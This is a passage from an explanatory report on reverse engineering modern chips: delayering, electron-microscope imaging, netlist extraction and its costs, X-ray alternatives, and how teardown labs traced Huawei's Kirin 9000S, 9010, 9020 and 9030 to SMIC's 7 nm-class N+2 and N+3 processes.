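Vias are the vertical plugs that join one wiring layer to the next.

### Stripping and photographing the layers

Laboratories often start by sacrificing one chip for a cross-section, because they need to know each layer's thickness and material before choosing how to remove it. They can etch a layer away with liquids, plasma or ion beams, or polish it off, but the surface has to stay flat. Torrance and James described a 65 nm Texas Instruments phone chip with metal layers as thin as 0.15 micrometres. On a die 10 mm wide, removing 0.15 micrometres more from one edge than from the other would strip away an entire layer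 of wiring there. Technicians also have to know when to stop, which they usually judge by checking the surface under a microscope.

Manufacturers use different materials in different layers and change them from one process to the next, so by 2009, when Chipworks was working on 45 nm chips, a laboratory needed more than a hundred delayering recipes. It also had to produce one sample of the chip at each metal layer and another at the transistor gates, or 13 samples for a chip with 12 metal layers.

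An over-etched layer cannot be recovered. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. The extra samples are a minor expense for a phone processor but a serious one for an accelerator, because each spare die requires buying another accelerator.

The microscope photographs a layer as a grid of small overlapping tiles, and the operator has to choose which electrons to collect. Backscattered electrons, which bounce back from slightly below the surface, separate metal from insulator clearly and are less sensitive to damage from delayering. Secondary electrons come from the surface and show finer detail, including the transistor gates, but they also show debris. In an article on TechInsights' 5 nm workflow, James, who co-wrote the Chipworks overview and is now an emeritus fellow at TechInsights, explains that backscattered images are easier to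 interpret but take longer to collect and have lower resolution.

Simpler methods were enough when chips had one layer of metal and features a micrometre or two wide. Engineers photographed the die through an optical microscope, taped the prints together and crawled over them on the floor, marking the wires by hand. Optical microscopes were good enough down to the 0.25 micrometre generation. From 0.18 micrometres onward, Chipworks needed electron microscopes, which it fitted with automated stages so that they could photograph a whole layer overnight.

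### Turning the images into a netlist

The stage that moves the die under the microscope is not accurate enough to place the tiles, so software has to work out their positions from the overlaps. For each pair of neighbouring tiles i and j, it finds the shift dᵢⱼ that makes the shared features line up. It then chooses positions x for all the tiles at once that minimise the total disagreement,

Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ − dᵢⱼ)².

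There are more overlaps than tiles, so a bad match leaves a large error and the software can discard that match. Bad matches are most common in repeating patterns, such as the dummy metal that manufacturers use to fill empty areas, because several shifts fit equally well. According to James, every seam at 5 nm has to be accurate to within one or two nanometres. Software then aligns the layers so that each via meets the wires it connects.

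Recognition converts grey images into outlines. The simplest method treats every pixel above a certain brightness as metal, but the right threshold varies from tile to tile, and there are thousands of tiles, too many to adjust by hand. Vias are harder to find than wires because they occupy very few pixels, so TechInsights photographs the same region twice, once with settings that favour the wires and once with settings that favour the vias. For the transistors, software can compare the image with a library of known standard cells. If the library is unknown, analysts have to build one from recurring patterns in the images.

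Researchers often score recognition software by the share of pixels it gets right, which can be misleading. A wire drawn slightly too wide along its whole length may be harmless, but a few wrong pixels in a narrow gap can connect two signals that should be separate. In 2018 a group that included Chris Pawlowicz proposed counting electrically significant differences instead. Karadağ and colleagues report that few researchers have adopted this measure.

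Netlist extraction follows the wires and vias from cell to cell and records what connects to what. Some earlier errors show up at this stage because they produce circuits that no engineer would design. Chipworks's software looked for wires that ended nowhere, vias with no wire attached, gates with no input and outputs shorted together. Such checks miss errors that produce a plausible circuit. If a processor has ten billion connections and the laboratory gets one in a million wrong, ten thousand wrong connections remain. Someone simulating the whole chip would run into them, though a patent lawyer interested in one block might never come across any.

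### How long the imaging takes

The time to photograph one layer is roughly

t = A ÷ (p² × r),

where A is the area, p the width of a pixel and r the number of pixels the microscope records per second. The estimates below are illustrative. They assume 10 million pixels a second and leave out overlaps, refocusing, stage movements and failed scans, all of which add time. The phone chip is 107 mm², about the size of Huawei's Kirin 9000s. The accelerator is 800 mm², which is near the largest die that a lithography tool can print in one exposure.

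| Area imaged | One layer, 5 nm pixels | One layer, 1 nm pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm² block | 1.1 hours | 28 hours |
| 107 mm² phone chip | 5 days | 124 days |
| 800 mm² accelerator | 37 days | 2.5 years |

Pixel size matters more than anything else in the table. James wants at least five to ten pixels across each feature. The finest wires in Samsung's Exynos 990, a phone processor, have gaps of only 6 nm between them, so he sets 1 nm as the largest usable pixel for the lower layers. With 5 nm pixels, each gap would be about one pixel wide. The wire widths and pitch that Ahmad and Wagner measured in the Kirin 9030 imply wider gaps of 8.5 to 11 nm, but 5 nm pixels would still be too coarse for its finest layer. They are suitable for the middle layers, and the thick power wiring at the top needs far fewer pixels.

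The same arithmetic explains why an overnight scan was enough in 2009. In twelve hours, a microscope that captures 10 million pixels a second can cover 173 mm² with 20 nm pixels, 11 mm² with 5 nm pixels, and less than 0.5 mm² with 1 nm pixels.

A rough estimate of the total imaging time assumes that each chip has 14 metal layers and a transistor layer, and that four of these 15 layers need 1 nm pixels while 5 nm is enough for the rest. One microscope would then need about a year and a half for the phone chip and 11 years for the accelerator. A second set of images for the vias could nearly double both times.

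Adding microscopes shortens the imaging time almost in proportion. Twenty microscopes would finish the phone chip in about four weeks and the accelerator in seven months, provided the laboratory had enough stripped dies to supply them. A die fits in only one microscope at a time, so imaging different parts of a layer on several machines at once requires a separate die for each machine, all stripped to the same depth.

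Imaging a smaller area saves far more time. One microscope would take about five days to image a square millimetre of the same 15 layers. The size of the area is probably the most important factor in the cost of circuit extraction, because most customers want to know about one block of a chip, and a floor plan often shows roughly where that block is.

Computing is a smaller obstacle than microscope time. TechInsights timed how long it took to match 567 tiles, each 16,384 pixels on a side, with generous overlaps. An ordinary processor took 33 hours, a graphics chip about three hours and rented cloud computers 17 minutes. A layer of the phone chip at 1 nm would need about 400,000 such tiles. At the same cloud speed, matching them would take a little over eight days, while taking the pictures would take 124 days. The images would fill about 107 terabytes at one byte per pixel, which any cloud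 provider can store.

### The gap between published research and current chips

Academic researchers work on chips much older than those at the leading edge. A survey by Karadağ and colleagues covers 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering, of which 87 concern recovering circuits from manufactured chips. The others deal with interpreting netlists or with FPGAs, chips that the customer configures after manufacture. Forty of the chip papers name a manufacturing node recent enough for the survey to plot, and most of these nodes lie between 180 and 28 nm, generations that reached production between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers deal with chips with fin transistors, and none with the gate-all-around transistors now in production at 2 nm. Another 39 papers do not disclose the node, so the number of fin papers could be somewhat higher.

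The published methods are also hard to check. The survey team found 30 sets of code, images or other material that researchers had released, spent at least six hours on any that would not run or reproduce, and could reproduce the key results of seven. The headline figure of 4% of all 187 papers makes this look worse than it is, because it counts every paper that released nothing as a failure. Only 18 papers had material that anyone could obtain, run and test, and seven of 18 is mediocre but not hopeless. Every tool the team could obtain ran, and the failures came mostly from missing chip images, netlists or scoring tools. At least two of the seven successes were by members of the survey team, who may be more careful than most about releasing their materials.

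This could mean that the technique stops working on modern chips, or that universities can't afford to apply it. There is good evidence for the second explanation. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues say that such costs concentrate practical use in national security and supply-chain assurance, where people have little reason to publish. Only 7% of papers with industry affiliations released their materials, and 10% of those with defence funding or affiliations, compared with 19% of the rest. There are also legal obstacles. A university that publishes images of a commercial chip may infringe the owner's rights, and EU export rules could treat open-source extraction tools as dual-use technology.

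The literature also differs from commercial practice in scale. Hepp and colleagues, at German research institutions, say a scan contains up to 1,000 images, while James describes tens of thousands for each layer. His article summarises a paper on extraction at 5 nm and beyond that Pawlowicz presented at a failure-analysis conference in 2021. The survey cites other papers from that conference but not this one, so its account of published work on advanced chips may be incomplete.

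Some of the difficulties, however, are technical and would remain even with more microscopes. Recognition software that works on one chip often fails on the next, because the shapes, materials and image quality all differ. Most of it also assumes clean images, which real delayering never produces. The survey predicts that people will always have to correct the output by hand. The number of corrections grows with the size of the circuit, so a company that can afford this work for a block may not be able to afford it for a whole processor.

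### What firms offer on advanced chips

TechInsights advertises "circuit extraction down to 3nm" in its *Reverse Engineering Subscriptions*, a much smaller node than any in the survey. The phrase could mean extracting all or only part of a 3 nm chip, but nearly all of the company's published report descriptions concern parts of chips.

The most advanced example is TechInsights' May 2026 design analysis of Apple's A19 Pro, a phone processor that TSMC makes on N3P, a version of its 3 nm process. *Apple A19 Pro SoC (TSMC N3P) CPU1 SoC Design Analysis* (2026) examines the working cells in one area of a processor core, and examines three other sites only for dummy cells. According to TechInsights' *Summary* (2026), the standard cells it covers make up about 70% of the area analysed. Customers get schematics of these cells and their layouts in GDSII, the format that chip designers use. TechInsights'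 *Apple A17 Pro SoC GPU Design Analysis* offered the same kind of material for part of an earlier 3 nm graphics processor.

These reports go well beyond a process analysis because a cell's schematic shows how its transistors form a logic gate. A cell library defines each cell but doesn't record which of the millions of copies on the die connect to which others, so it is not a netlist of the processor. Netlist extraction does need those cell definitions, though, and a laboratory that has them from one chip has a head start on any other chip that uses the same library.

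Other reports trace the connections within a chosen block. In *CircuitVision Analysis of Selected Blocks on the Samsung Shannon 5100 5G Modem*, TechInsights promises full schematics for an input buffer, two clock-generating circuits, the memory input and output buffers and four blocks of SRAM. According to *Business Overview*, from the company's Japanese branch, such a report includes a circuit diagram with several levels of detail, pictures linked to the diagram, and a list of where signals begin and end. The list covers only signals "relevant to the project scope", so the customer evidently pays for an agreed part of the chip.

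At least three kinds of report exist for Apple's A16, a 4 nm processor, and they could easily be confused. TechInsights sells a process analysis based on cross-sections and materials. Yole SystemPlus delayered the die for *Apple A16 Bionic System-on-Chip*, which includes a floor plan and a cost estimate but lists no extracted circuit among its contents. The third kind, a circuit analysis that TechInsights announced in June 2023, is the only one that shows someone traced the wiring. *Secrets in Apple's A16 Bionic Chip Revealed!* discloses just one finding, that the memory interface has an extra timing signal.

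A teardown firm can take detailed electron microscope images of a chip or identify a new process without extracting the circuit. TechInsights' standard floor plan report gives the sizes of the main blocks and includes top-down images of the fins, gates, contacts and finest metal, but these are sample images that support measurements. In July 2023, TechInsights found Samsung's 3 nm gate-all-around process in a bitcoin-mining chip. This finding identified the process, and no academic paper on circuit extraction has reached that generation.

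It is not publicly known whether anyone has extracted the full netlist of a recent processor, and a client who ordered this would have no reason to announce it. TechInsights offers full extraction as a service and warns in *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering* that such projects "can take several months". That duration fits the estimate above for a phone chip imaged on many microscopes, but it fits a small chip imaged on one microscope equally well. The tens of thousands of images James mentions also suggest partial jobs. At 1 nm per pixel, 50,000 tiles of the size he gives would cover about 13 mm², an eighth of a phone processor.

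The commercial record is therefore good evidence that the technique works on parts of 3 nm chips, and that academic papers are absent at these nodes mostly because of money, equipment and legal caution. The evidence is much weaker for whole processors. Judging by the arithmetic, a rich customer could probably get the images, but nobody has publicly shown that the resulting netlist would be accurate enough to use. The laboratories are still investing, and TechInsights has bought a Raith CHIPSCANNER, an electron microscope designed to photograph large areas of a chip, and a new transmission electron microscope in preparation for 2 nm.

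### Imaging with X-rays instead

X-rays can pass through all the layers at once, which would avoid delayering, the riskiest stage of the process. The sharpest X-ray method is ptychography, in which a narrow beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps and a detector records the pattern of scattered rays at each position. Because neighbouring spots overlap, an algorithm can reconstruct an image from the patterns without a lens to form it. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

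Holler and colleagues used ptychography to image a 22 nm chip at a resolution of 14.6 nm, according to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022). They later imaged a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nm with laminography, a variant that tilts the sample and suits flat objects such as dies. Both chips belong to generations that use fin-shaped transistors, so X-ray researchers have imaged more advanced nodes than most of the delayering literature covers. But neither resolution would be enough to distinguish wires with gaps of 6 to 11 nm between them.

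Speed is the larger problem. A laminography scan needs a few thousand angles with several hundred beam positions at each, or around a million exposures, according to *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023). Both of these papers use machine learning to reduce that number. The scan also needs a beam so bright and coherent that it typically comes from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, according to *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022). A firm would have to apply for time on a synchrotron run by someone else.

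Laboratory X-ray machines don't need a synchrotron, but they are slower and their images are less sharp. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), researchers reconstructed about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, and judged that under two hours would have given similar quality. If the wiring on the 107 mm² phone chip were 10 micrometres thick, it would contain nearly 900,000 regions of that size, and one machine working at two hours per region would need about 200 years to image them all.

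X-ray imaging described as "non-destructive" can still leave a chip unusable. The team designing the 3000-pixel spectrometer has to prepare its samples in a way that stops the chip from working. The structure survives, so someone can repeat the measurement, which is valuable in a dispute, but the owner does not get a working accelerator back. For now, X-rays are more useful for checking small regions than for reading out a whole processor.

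### Automating recognition and interpretation

Machine learning already does much of the recognition. TechInsights trained networks to translate microscope images directly into outlines of wires, and found them more accurate than brightness thresholds. Its first networks for vias also outperformed thresholds but were not good enough, so the company added a second kind of network. James reports that this gave similar results.

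Most such networks need large numbers of labelled images, in which somebody has already marked the correct answer. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce that labour, all covered in the survey by Karadağ and colleagues. Some generate artificial microscope images from a known layout, which supplies the labels. In 2025 Cheng, Yu and Zhang got promising results from synthetic images, but networks trained on one chip still transfer poorly to another. Cheng, Tee and colleagues worked on adapting a network to a new chip without new labels, while Rothaug and colleagues tried to make training without any labels more stable. A 2024 project adapted Segment Anything, Meta's general-purpose model for outlining objects in photographs, to chip images. If any of these approaches succeeds fully, an analyst could move to an unfamiliar chip without spending weeks labelling examples, which would remove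 one of the main labour costs.

A correct netlist is still very hard to understand, because manufacturing preserves the gates but not the designer's names and structure. Researchers call the result a "sea of gates". Analysts first divide the gates into groups, for instance by looking for bits that pass through identical logic and so probably belong to the same number. They then compare each group with known modules such as adders, and can use a formal solver to prove that a match is exact. Finally, they work out how the modules work together and what the whole circuit is for.

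Researchers have automated the early steps of this sequence far better than the later ones. Almost all the published algorithms assume an error-free netlist, and some do their grouping on designs much tidier than commercial ones. In 2024 Klix and colleagues combined several methods on an FPGA design and produced a Python program that reproduced the circuit's behaviour, but this took a good deal of manual work. The survey found only manual analysis by experts for the last step, which is understanding what the circuit is for.

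Language models barely appear in this literature. The nearest example in the survey is a 2025 method that groups bits into words using models in the style of BERT, an early language model from Google. This scarcity is weak evidence about what current models could do, since the survey's search for papers ended in December 2025. A netlist is text, and interpreting it resembles reading undocumented code, which newer models do well. Interpretation is therefore the part of the job most likely to become cheaper quickly. Delayering and imaging will probably change more slowly, because they depend on microscope hours and spare chips.

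## How the Kirin 9000S was traced to SMIC's 7 nm process

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on 29 August 2023 for 6,999 yuan, without a launch event or advance publicity. According to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023), the company advertised satellite calls but did not say how powerful the phone's processor was. Buyers posted speed tests suggesting that the phone could download faster than leading 5G models. These speeds were surprising because Huawei had lost access to TSMC in late 2020 and its flagships had since used Qualcomm processors limited to 4G.

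Nobody outside Huawei knew who had made the chip, the Kirin 9000S. It could have been old TSMC stock, or SMIC could have made it on a process that US export controls were supposed to block. TrendForce's *Huawei Mate 60's Kirin 9000s* (2023) reported talk of a 5 nm process the day after the phone went on sale. These explanations imply different dimensions in the silicon, so a laboratory could tell them apart with a few cross-sections, without extracting any of the circuit.

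### The Bitcoin-mining chip of 2022

TechInsights already had a reason to suspect SMIC. In 2022 it bought a MinerVa7, a chip that only mines Bitcoin, on the open market. According to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, the die measured only 19.3 mm², each mining machine held 360 of them, and MinerVa said production began in July 2021. SMIC had announced a 7 nm-class process in early 2020, but few people took it seriously. Dan Hutcheson, TechInsights's vice chair, admitted in TechInsights' *SEMICON West. SMIC’s 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics* that he had not believed the process was commercially feasible.

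It was debatable whether the miner's process deserved the name 7 nm. The analyst Scotten Jones laid out both sides in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022), though he would not publish the exact pitches he had. The fins were further apart than on TSMC's 10 nm process, and the gates and M2 wires had the same pitches. But the standard cells were only six tracks (M2 wire pitches) high, compared with 8.25 on TSMC's 10 nm process. SMIC also used a single diffusion break between cells, which TSMC did not adopt until its second version of 7 nm. The short cells and narrow breaks made up for the loose pitches, and Jones put the density at 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

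TechInsights came to the same conclusion, mainly from the cell height. Peter Clarke pointed out in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that TechInsights' public documents left out the M1 pitch, one of the key dimensions. TechInsights had said that the first images suggested a "close copy" of TSMC's process. Jones disagreed, and his argument seems stronger, because SMIC's process has a cell separation that TSMC's original 7 nm process lacked, and a copy would presumably have had TSMC's pitches.

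The miner was weak evidence that SMIC could make a phone processor. Mining repeats one small calculation, so a miner's design can tolerate variation between transistors. A phone processor needs large blocks of SRAM, in which millions of memory cells all have to work. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* therefore suggested only that the chip "may be leading to" a true 7 nm process with memory cells. TechInsights called the miner's process N+1.

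### What TechInsights found in the phone

Bloomberg News commissioned TechInsights to tear down the Mate 60 Pro. When the phone reached Ottawa, TechInsights announced that it was looking for SMIC's next process, N+2, with SRAM built in. It had a result within about a day of starting work. Bloomberg published first, and Reuters received the report on 4 September, six days after the phone went on sale.

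The package carried the model number Hi36A0 and the revision code GFCV120. These markings showed that HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, had designed the chip, but not who had manufactured it.

The analysts compared the die with that of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5 nm process in 2020. TechInsights measured the new die at 107 mm² and the old one at 105 mm², a difference too small to prove much. The layout was better evidence, because TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process* describes a different floor plan that included processor and graphics cores of Huawei's own design. The Kirin 9000S was therefore a new chip, not a relabelled Kirin 9000.

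TechInsights' first measurements showed that the chip's features were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those of any 5 nm process it had on file. Further measurements of the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the pitches of the lowest metal layers put the chip at 7 nm.

The 7 nm finding did not identify the manufacturer, because TSMC and Samsung also made 7 nm chips. TechInsights attributed the die to SMIC from "various identifying features" that it did not describe in public. These probably included design choices it had seen in the miner a year earlier, which would explain how it worked so quickly. The attribution to SMIC is the hardest step in the argument to check and the most politically important.

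TechInsights made public the two die areas, the ranking between 14 nm and 5 nm, and the names of the dimensions it had measured. A short briefing, *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, was free to people who registered. Subscribers got the pitches and the cross-sections behind them, as well as *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, which reconstructs the hundreds of steps in the manufacturing sequence. Most people who repeated the finding in September 2023 were therefore trusting TechInsights' reputation.

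Yole Group also took the phone apart later and counted 13 metal layers in the chip, according to its *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. Its analysts confirmed that the process had changed but only assumed that the new one was SMIC's, so their work is better evidence that the chip was new than that SMIC made it.

### The theory that Huawei had stockpiled the chip

Some people remained unconvinced. In October, Gizmochina (2023) reported an anonymous tipster's claim that the Kirin 9000S was really a Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made before the cutoff. A photograph of the package showed the number 2035, which the tipster read as the 35th week of 2020, the last week of August. TSMC was still supplying Huawei then, so the date fits the claim.

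The chip can't be a Kirin 9000, because TechInsights found neither the Kirin 9000's layout nor its 5 nm dimensions on the die. The number on the package may not be a date, or Huawei may have printed a misleading one. The die is more reliable evidence than the package, which can carry any number, because nobody can change the distance between transistor gates after manufacture.

Another Huawei chip showed that TechInsights could recognise old stock. When Huawei released the Qingyun L540 laptop, people wondered whether its Kirin 9006C processor was a further Chinese advance. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* concluded "with high confidence" that TSMC had made it. Announcing a Chinese 5 nm chip would have brought TechInsights more publicity, so this result is some reassurance that the firm does not simply report whatever makes the best headline. TechInsights also found the package markings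 of Huawei's TSMC-made and SMIC-made processors remarkably similar, which is another reason to distrust markings as evidence of who made a chip.

### Why analysts concluded that SMIC had no EUV

TechInsights described N+2 as the most advanced Chinese process it had found that worked without EUV and could support a full phone processor. The images alone do not show that SMIC did not use EUV. When people asked in 2022 whether the analysis of the miner revealed which tools were used to make it, Jason Abt answered in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* that it revealed structures, materials and dimensions, but there was "no way to specifically identify" the equipment.

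The conclusion also rests on two facts: the United States had blocked shipments of EUV tools to China, and a factory can make 7 nm chips without them. Dick James wrote in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had both done so with DUV tools, although production takes longer and yields are probably lower. He thought the idea that 7 nm requires EUV came from the publicity around the sanctions.

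Measurements that SemiAnalysis published in 2026 imply that the finest wires on N+2 have a pitch of about 40 nm, which is about the limit for DUV with double patterning. The cross-sections therefore show that SMIC did not need EUV, but the reason to believe it had no EUV machines is the export ban.

TechInsights sometimes claimed more than this. The title of its *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* implies that SMIC used no Western tools, but the text refers only to restrictions on the most advanced ones. SMIC had been able to buy DUV tools for years, and SemiAnalysis noted in 2022 that almost all the equipment on SMIC's 14 nm line could also make 7 nm chips. The title implies much greater Chinese self-sufficiency than any laboratory could support.

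### The reaction in Washington

The White House did not immediately accept the finding. On 5 September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the government needed "more information about precisely its character and composition", as CNN (2023) reported. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, referred to a "purported 7nm chip" in a statement that WTTL's *All Eyes on Phones* reproduced. TechInsights was already selling a process analysis, which measures a chip's character and composition.

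Within two weeks, politicians were treating the finding as fact. Ten members of Congress, four of them committee chairs, asked the administration how SMIC and Huawei had made the chip despite the controls. Radio Free Asia (2023) reported their request but wrongly attributed to Huawei the claim that the chip came from SMIC's 7 nm process. The claim came from a laboratory in Ottawa, and neither Huawei nor SMIC had answered Reuters's questions.

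Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was visiting China when the phone went on sale. On 19 September she told a House committee that she was "upset" but that the government had no evidence SMIC could make 7 nm chips "at scale", according to CNN's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*. She also promised to investigate any credible evidence that a company had evaded the controls. Two weeks later she told a Senate committee that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed "different tools" for enforcement, according to Lim's (2023) *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*. On 6 October two Republican committee chairs wrote to Sullivan, citing SMIC's progress as evidence that the Commerce Department had failed to update and enforce its rules (McCaul and Gallagher, 2023).

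By April 2024 Raimondo had a more favourable interpretation of the chip. She told CBS News that it showed "the export controls are working" because it was years behind American chips (Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*). At about the same time, The Edge Malaysia published a Bloomberg report that US officials were considering further sanctions.

Raimondo and her critics could both accept every measurement TechInsights had made. They disagreed about what would have happened without the controls, which a cross-section cannot show. The rules that the two chairmen wanted enforced date from 7 October 2022, fifteen months after MinerVa's chip went into production in July 2021. The rules therefore could not have stopped SMIC from developing a 7 nm-class process, though they might have limited how far it could expand or improve one. Whether anyone broke the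 law depends on which tools SMIC bought, when, and under what licences, and the evidence for that is in customs and licensing records.

### Two more phones on the same process

Huawei's next processor, the Kirin 9010, appeared in the Pura 70 phones in April 2024. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9010 Powers the Huawei Pura 70 Ultra* identified the process as N+2 again, "with high confidence". The repair company iFixit also opened one of the phones and found that the chip had the same model number as the 9000S, with only the revision code changed from GFCV120 to GFCV121. One of its experts considered this unusual for a new chip, according to iFixit's *Huawei’s Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China’s Semiconductor Ambitions*.

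The next chip, the Kirin 9020, went into the Mate 70 phones at the end of 2024. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* found that it was made on N+2, with the same minimum feature sizes as before and a new floor plan. Rumours had predicted a Kirin 9100 on a 5 nm process. The 9020's die measured 136.6 mm², 15% larger than the 9010's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall*. This puts the 9010 at about 119 mm², compared with 107 mm² for the 9000S, so the 9010 was probably more than a relabelled 9000S despite sharing its model number.

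Huawei was improving its chips by making them bigger, which is expensive because fewer dies fit on each wafer. By the usual formula, a 300 mm wafer holds nearly 600 dies the size of the 9000S but only about 460 the size of the 9020, before losses to defects.

According to a news report on SemiWiki, Huawei did not show customers a chip's name for about five years, until a software update for the Pura 80 revealed the Kirin 9020. During that time, teardowns were the only public source of information about Huawei's phone processors.

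### The Kirin 9030 and N+3

SMIC's next process appeared in the Mate 80 phones. On 11 December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the Kirin 9030's process as N+3, a scaled-down version of N+2. TechInsights described it as denser than N+2 but still "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, but they leave very different impressions. The density figures that would have settled the matter were in the paid report.

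Without the figures, journalists had to guess from TechInsights' description of N+3 as a "scaled extension" of N+2. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* took this to mean that the fin pitch, gate pitch and basic transistor shape had hardly changed. But when SemiAnalysis published its own measurements six months later, they showed that the gate pitch had fallen by 9.5%, and so had the cell height.

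Ahmad and Wagner cut sections through all three types of processor core in the Kirin 9030 and found the same 228 nm cell height in each. They give some of their comparisons with N+2 only as percentages, so the N+2 pitches in this table are calculated from those percentages.

| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
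| M0 pitch | About 40 nm | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | 92.8 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The densities come from the formula for processes with a single diffusion break, 1.474 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height). For N+2, the product is 63 × 252 = 15,876 square nanometres, or 0.015876 square micrometres, which gives 92.8 million transistors per square millimetre. For N+3, it is 57 × 228 = 12,996 square nanometres, which gives 113.4 million, the figure Ahmad and Wagner publish. The N+2 figure is valid only if SMIC used a single break there too, which is likely because Jones had already found one on N+1.

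N+3 is therefore 22% denser than N+2. If Jones calculated his 89 million in the same way, N+2 was only about 4% denser than N+1, the process in the Bitcoin miner. The Mate 60 Pro was important because it showed that SMIC could now build working SRAM and a complete phone processor, and supply enough processors for a flagship phone.

Jones had suggested in 2022 that SMIC could match the pitches of TSMC's first 7 nm process, keep its own compact cells, and reach a second-generation 7 nm or even a 6 nm process in 2023. Matching TSMC would have meant a gate pitch of 57 nm and an M2 pitch of 40 nm. SMIC's N+2 process reached neither in 2023. N+3 reached both, two years later than Jones had thought reasonable.

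SMIC shortened the cells partly by placing the contact to each gate directly above the active part of the transistor instead of to one side, a technique TSMC does not use on N6. It also fit five M0 wires between the power lines of each cell, compared with four in N+2. The fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. Taller, thinner fins in principle give the gate better control of the current, but they are also more fragile.

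Photographs of whole dies provide a separate check on the density. Based on the pitches, each cell should take up 18% less area on N+3 than on N+2. The middle-sized processor cores, whose design hardly changed between the 9020 and the 9030, shrank by about 22%, and the blocks of cache memory by about 18%. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the cores' extra shrinkage to better layout. These areas were measured independently of the few thin slices used to measure the pitches, so the agreement is good evidence that the slices were representative.

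TechInsights gives its N+3 dimensions only to subscribers, so the two laboratories' results cannot be compared number by number, but they broadly agree. SemiAnalysis's figure of 113.4 million is 18% below the 137.6 million that Angstronomics measured for TSMC's N5, which fits TechInsights's description of a process well short of 5 nm. The N+2 numbers may not be independent. Ahmad and Wagner had not opened a Kirin 9020 and do not say where their N+2 cell height came from, so it could be TechInsights's own measurement.

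### Wires tighter than Intel's

SemiAnalysis's headline comparison with the 36 nm wires in Intel's Panther Lake is accurate, but it covers only M0, the lowest layer of wiring, whose short wires mostly connect transistors within a single cell. SMIC made these wires finer because it needed to fit an extra one into a shorter cell. Intel had less need to pack wires tightly on the front of the chip because its power wiring is on the back.

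The density formula uses the gate pitch and the cell height, but not the M0 pitch. Ahmad and Wagner's 38% gap implies about 183 million transistors per square millimetre for Intel's densest 18A cells, 61% more than N+3. They estimate about 164 million for the taller, faster cells that Panther Lake mostly uses, so the Intel chip still fits 44% more transistors than N+3 into the same area, despite its wider wires.

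The narrow wires are also difficult to make, because at a 32.5 nm pitch SMIC has to use quadruple patterning, which adds steps that must align to within a few nanometres. In SemiAnalysis's cross-sections, the M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those of the layers above, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to the tight pitch and the depth of the trenches. A tight wire pitch is therefore not by itself evidence of a better process, and for SMIC it is one of the biggest manufacturing problems.

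The finished chips also perform worse than the headline suggests. In the tests that Ahmad and Wagner collected, Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is more than five times the work per watt. The results show that you can tell little about a processor from a single pitch. They don't compare SMIC's process directly with Intel's 18A, because some of the gap comes from Apple's design and Apple's chips use TSMC processes.

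### Yield, volume and cost

No one has measured SMIC's yield from a finished phone. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights wrote that N+3 was "expected to face significant yield challenges" because of its fine metal pitch. Krishnamurthy has seen the structures, so this is a reasonable forecast, but it is not a measurement. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* reported a much more specific claim from an unnamed analyst, that SMIC was producing 3,000 wafers a month of its "5 nm" process with a yield of 20%. The source is weak, and no image could confirm or refute the claim.

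The number of working chips depends heavily on the yield. A wafer holds about 450 dies the size of the Kirin 9030, so 3,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would give 270,000 working chips. At 70%, which PhoneArena gives as the usual minimum for mass production, the same wafers would give 945,000.

Yole Group estimated that Huawei shipped 43 million phones in 2023, but most of them must have been other models, because the Mate 60 Pro was on sale for only the last four months of that year. Huawei's continued use of N+2 in later flagships is better evidence that the process was more than a demonstration. A steady supply of phones does not prove that SMIC makes a profit on the chips, however. James pointed out in 2023 that China could ignore profit if it wanted the chips for national security. He also said SMIC could use multipatterning to reach 5 nm and perhaps 3 nm, though with lower yields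 and higher costs.

### Stacked dies and licensed factories

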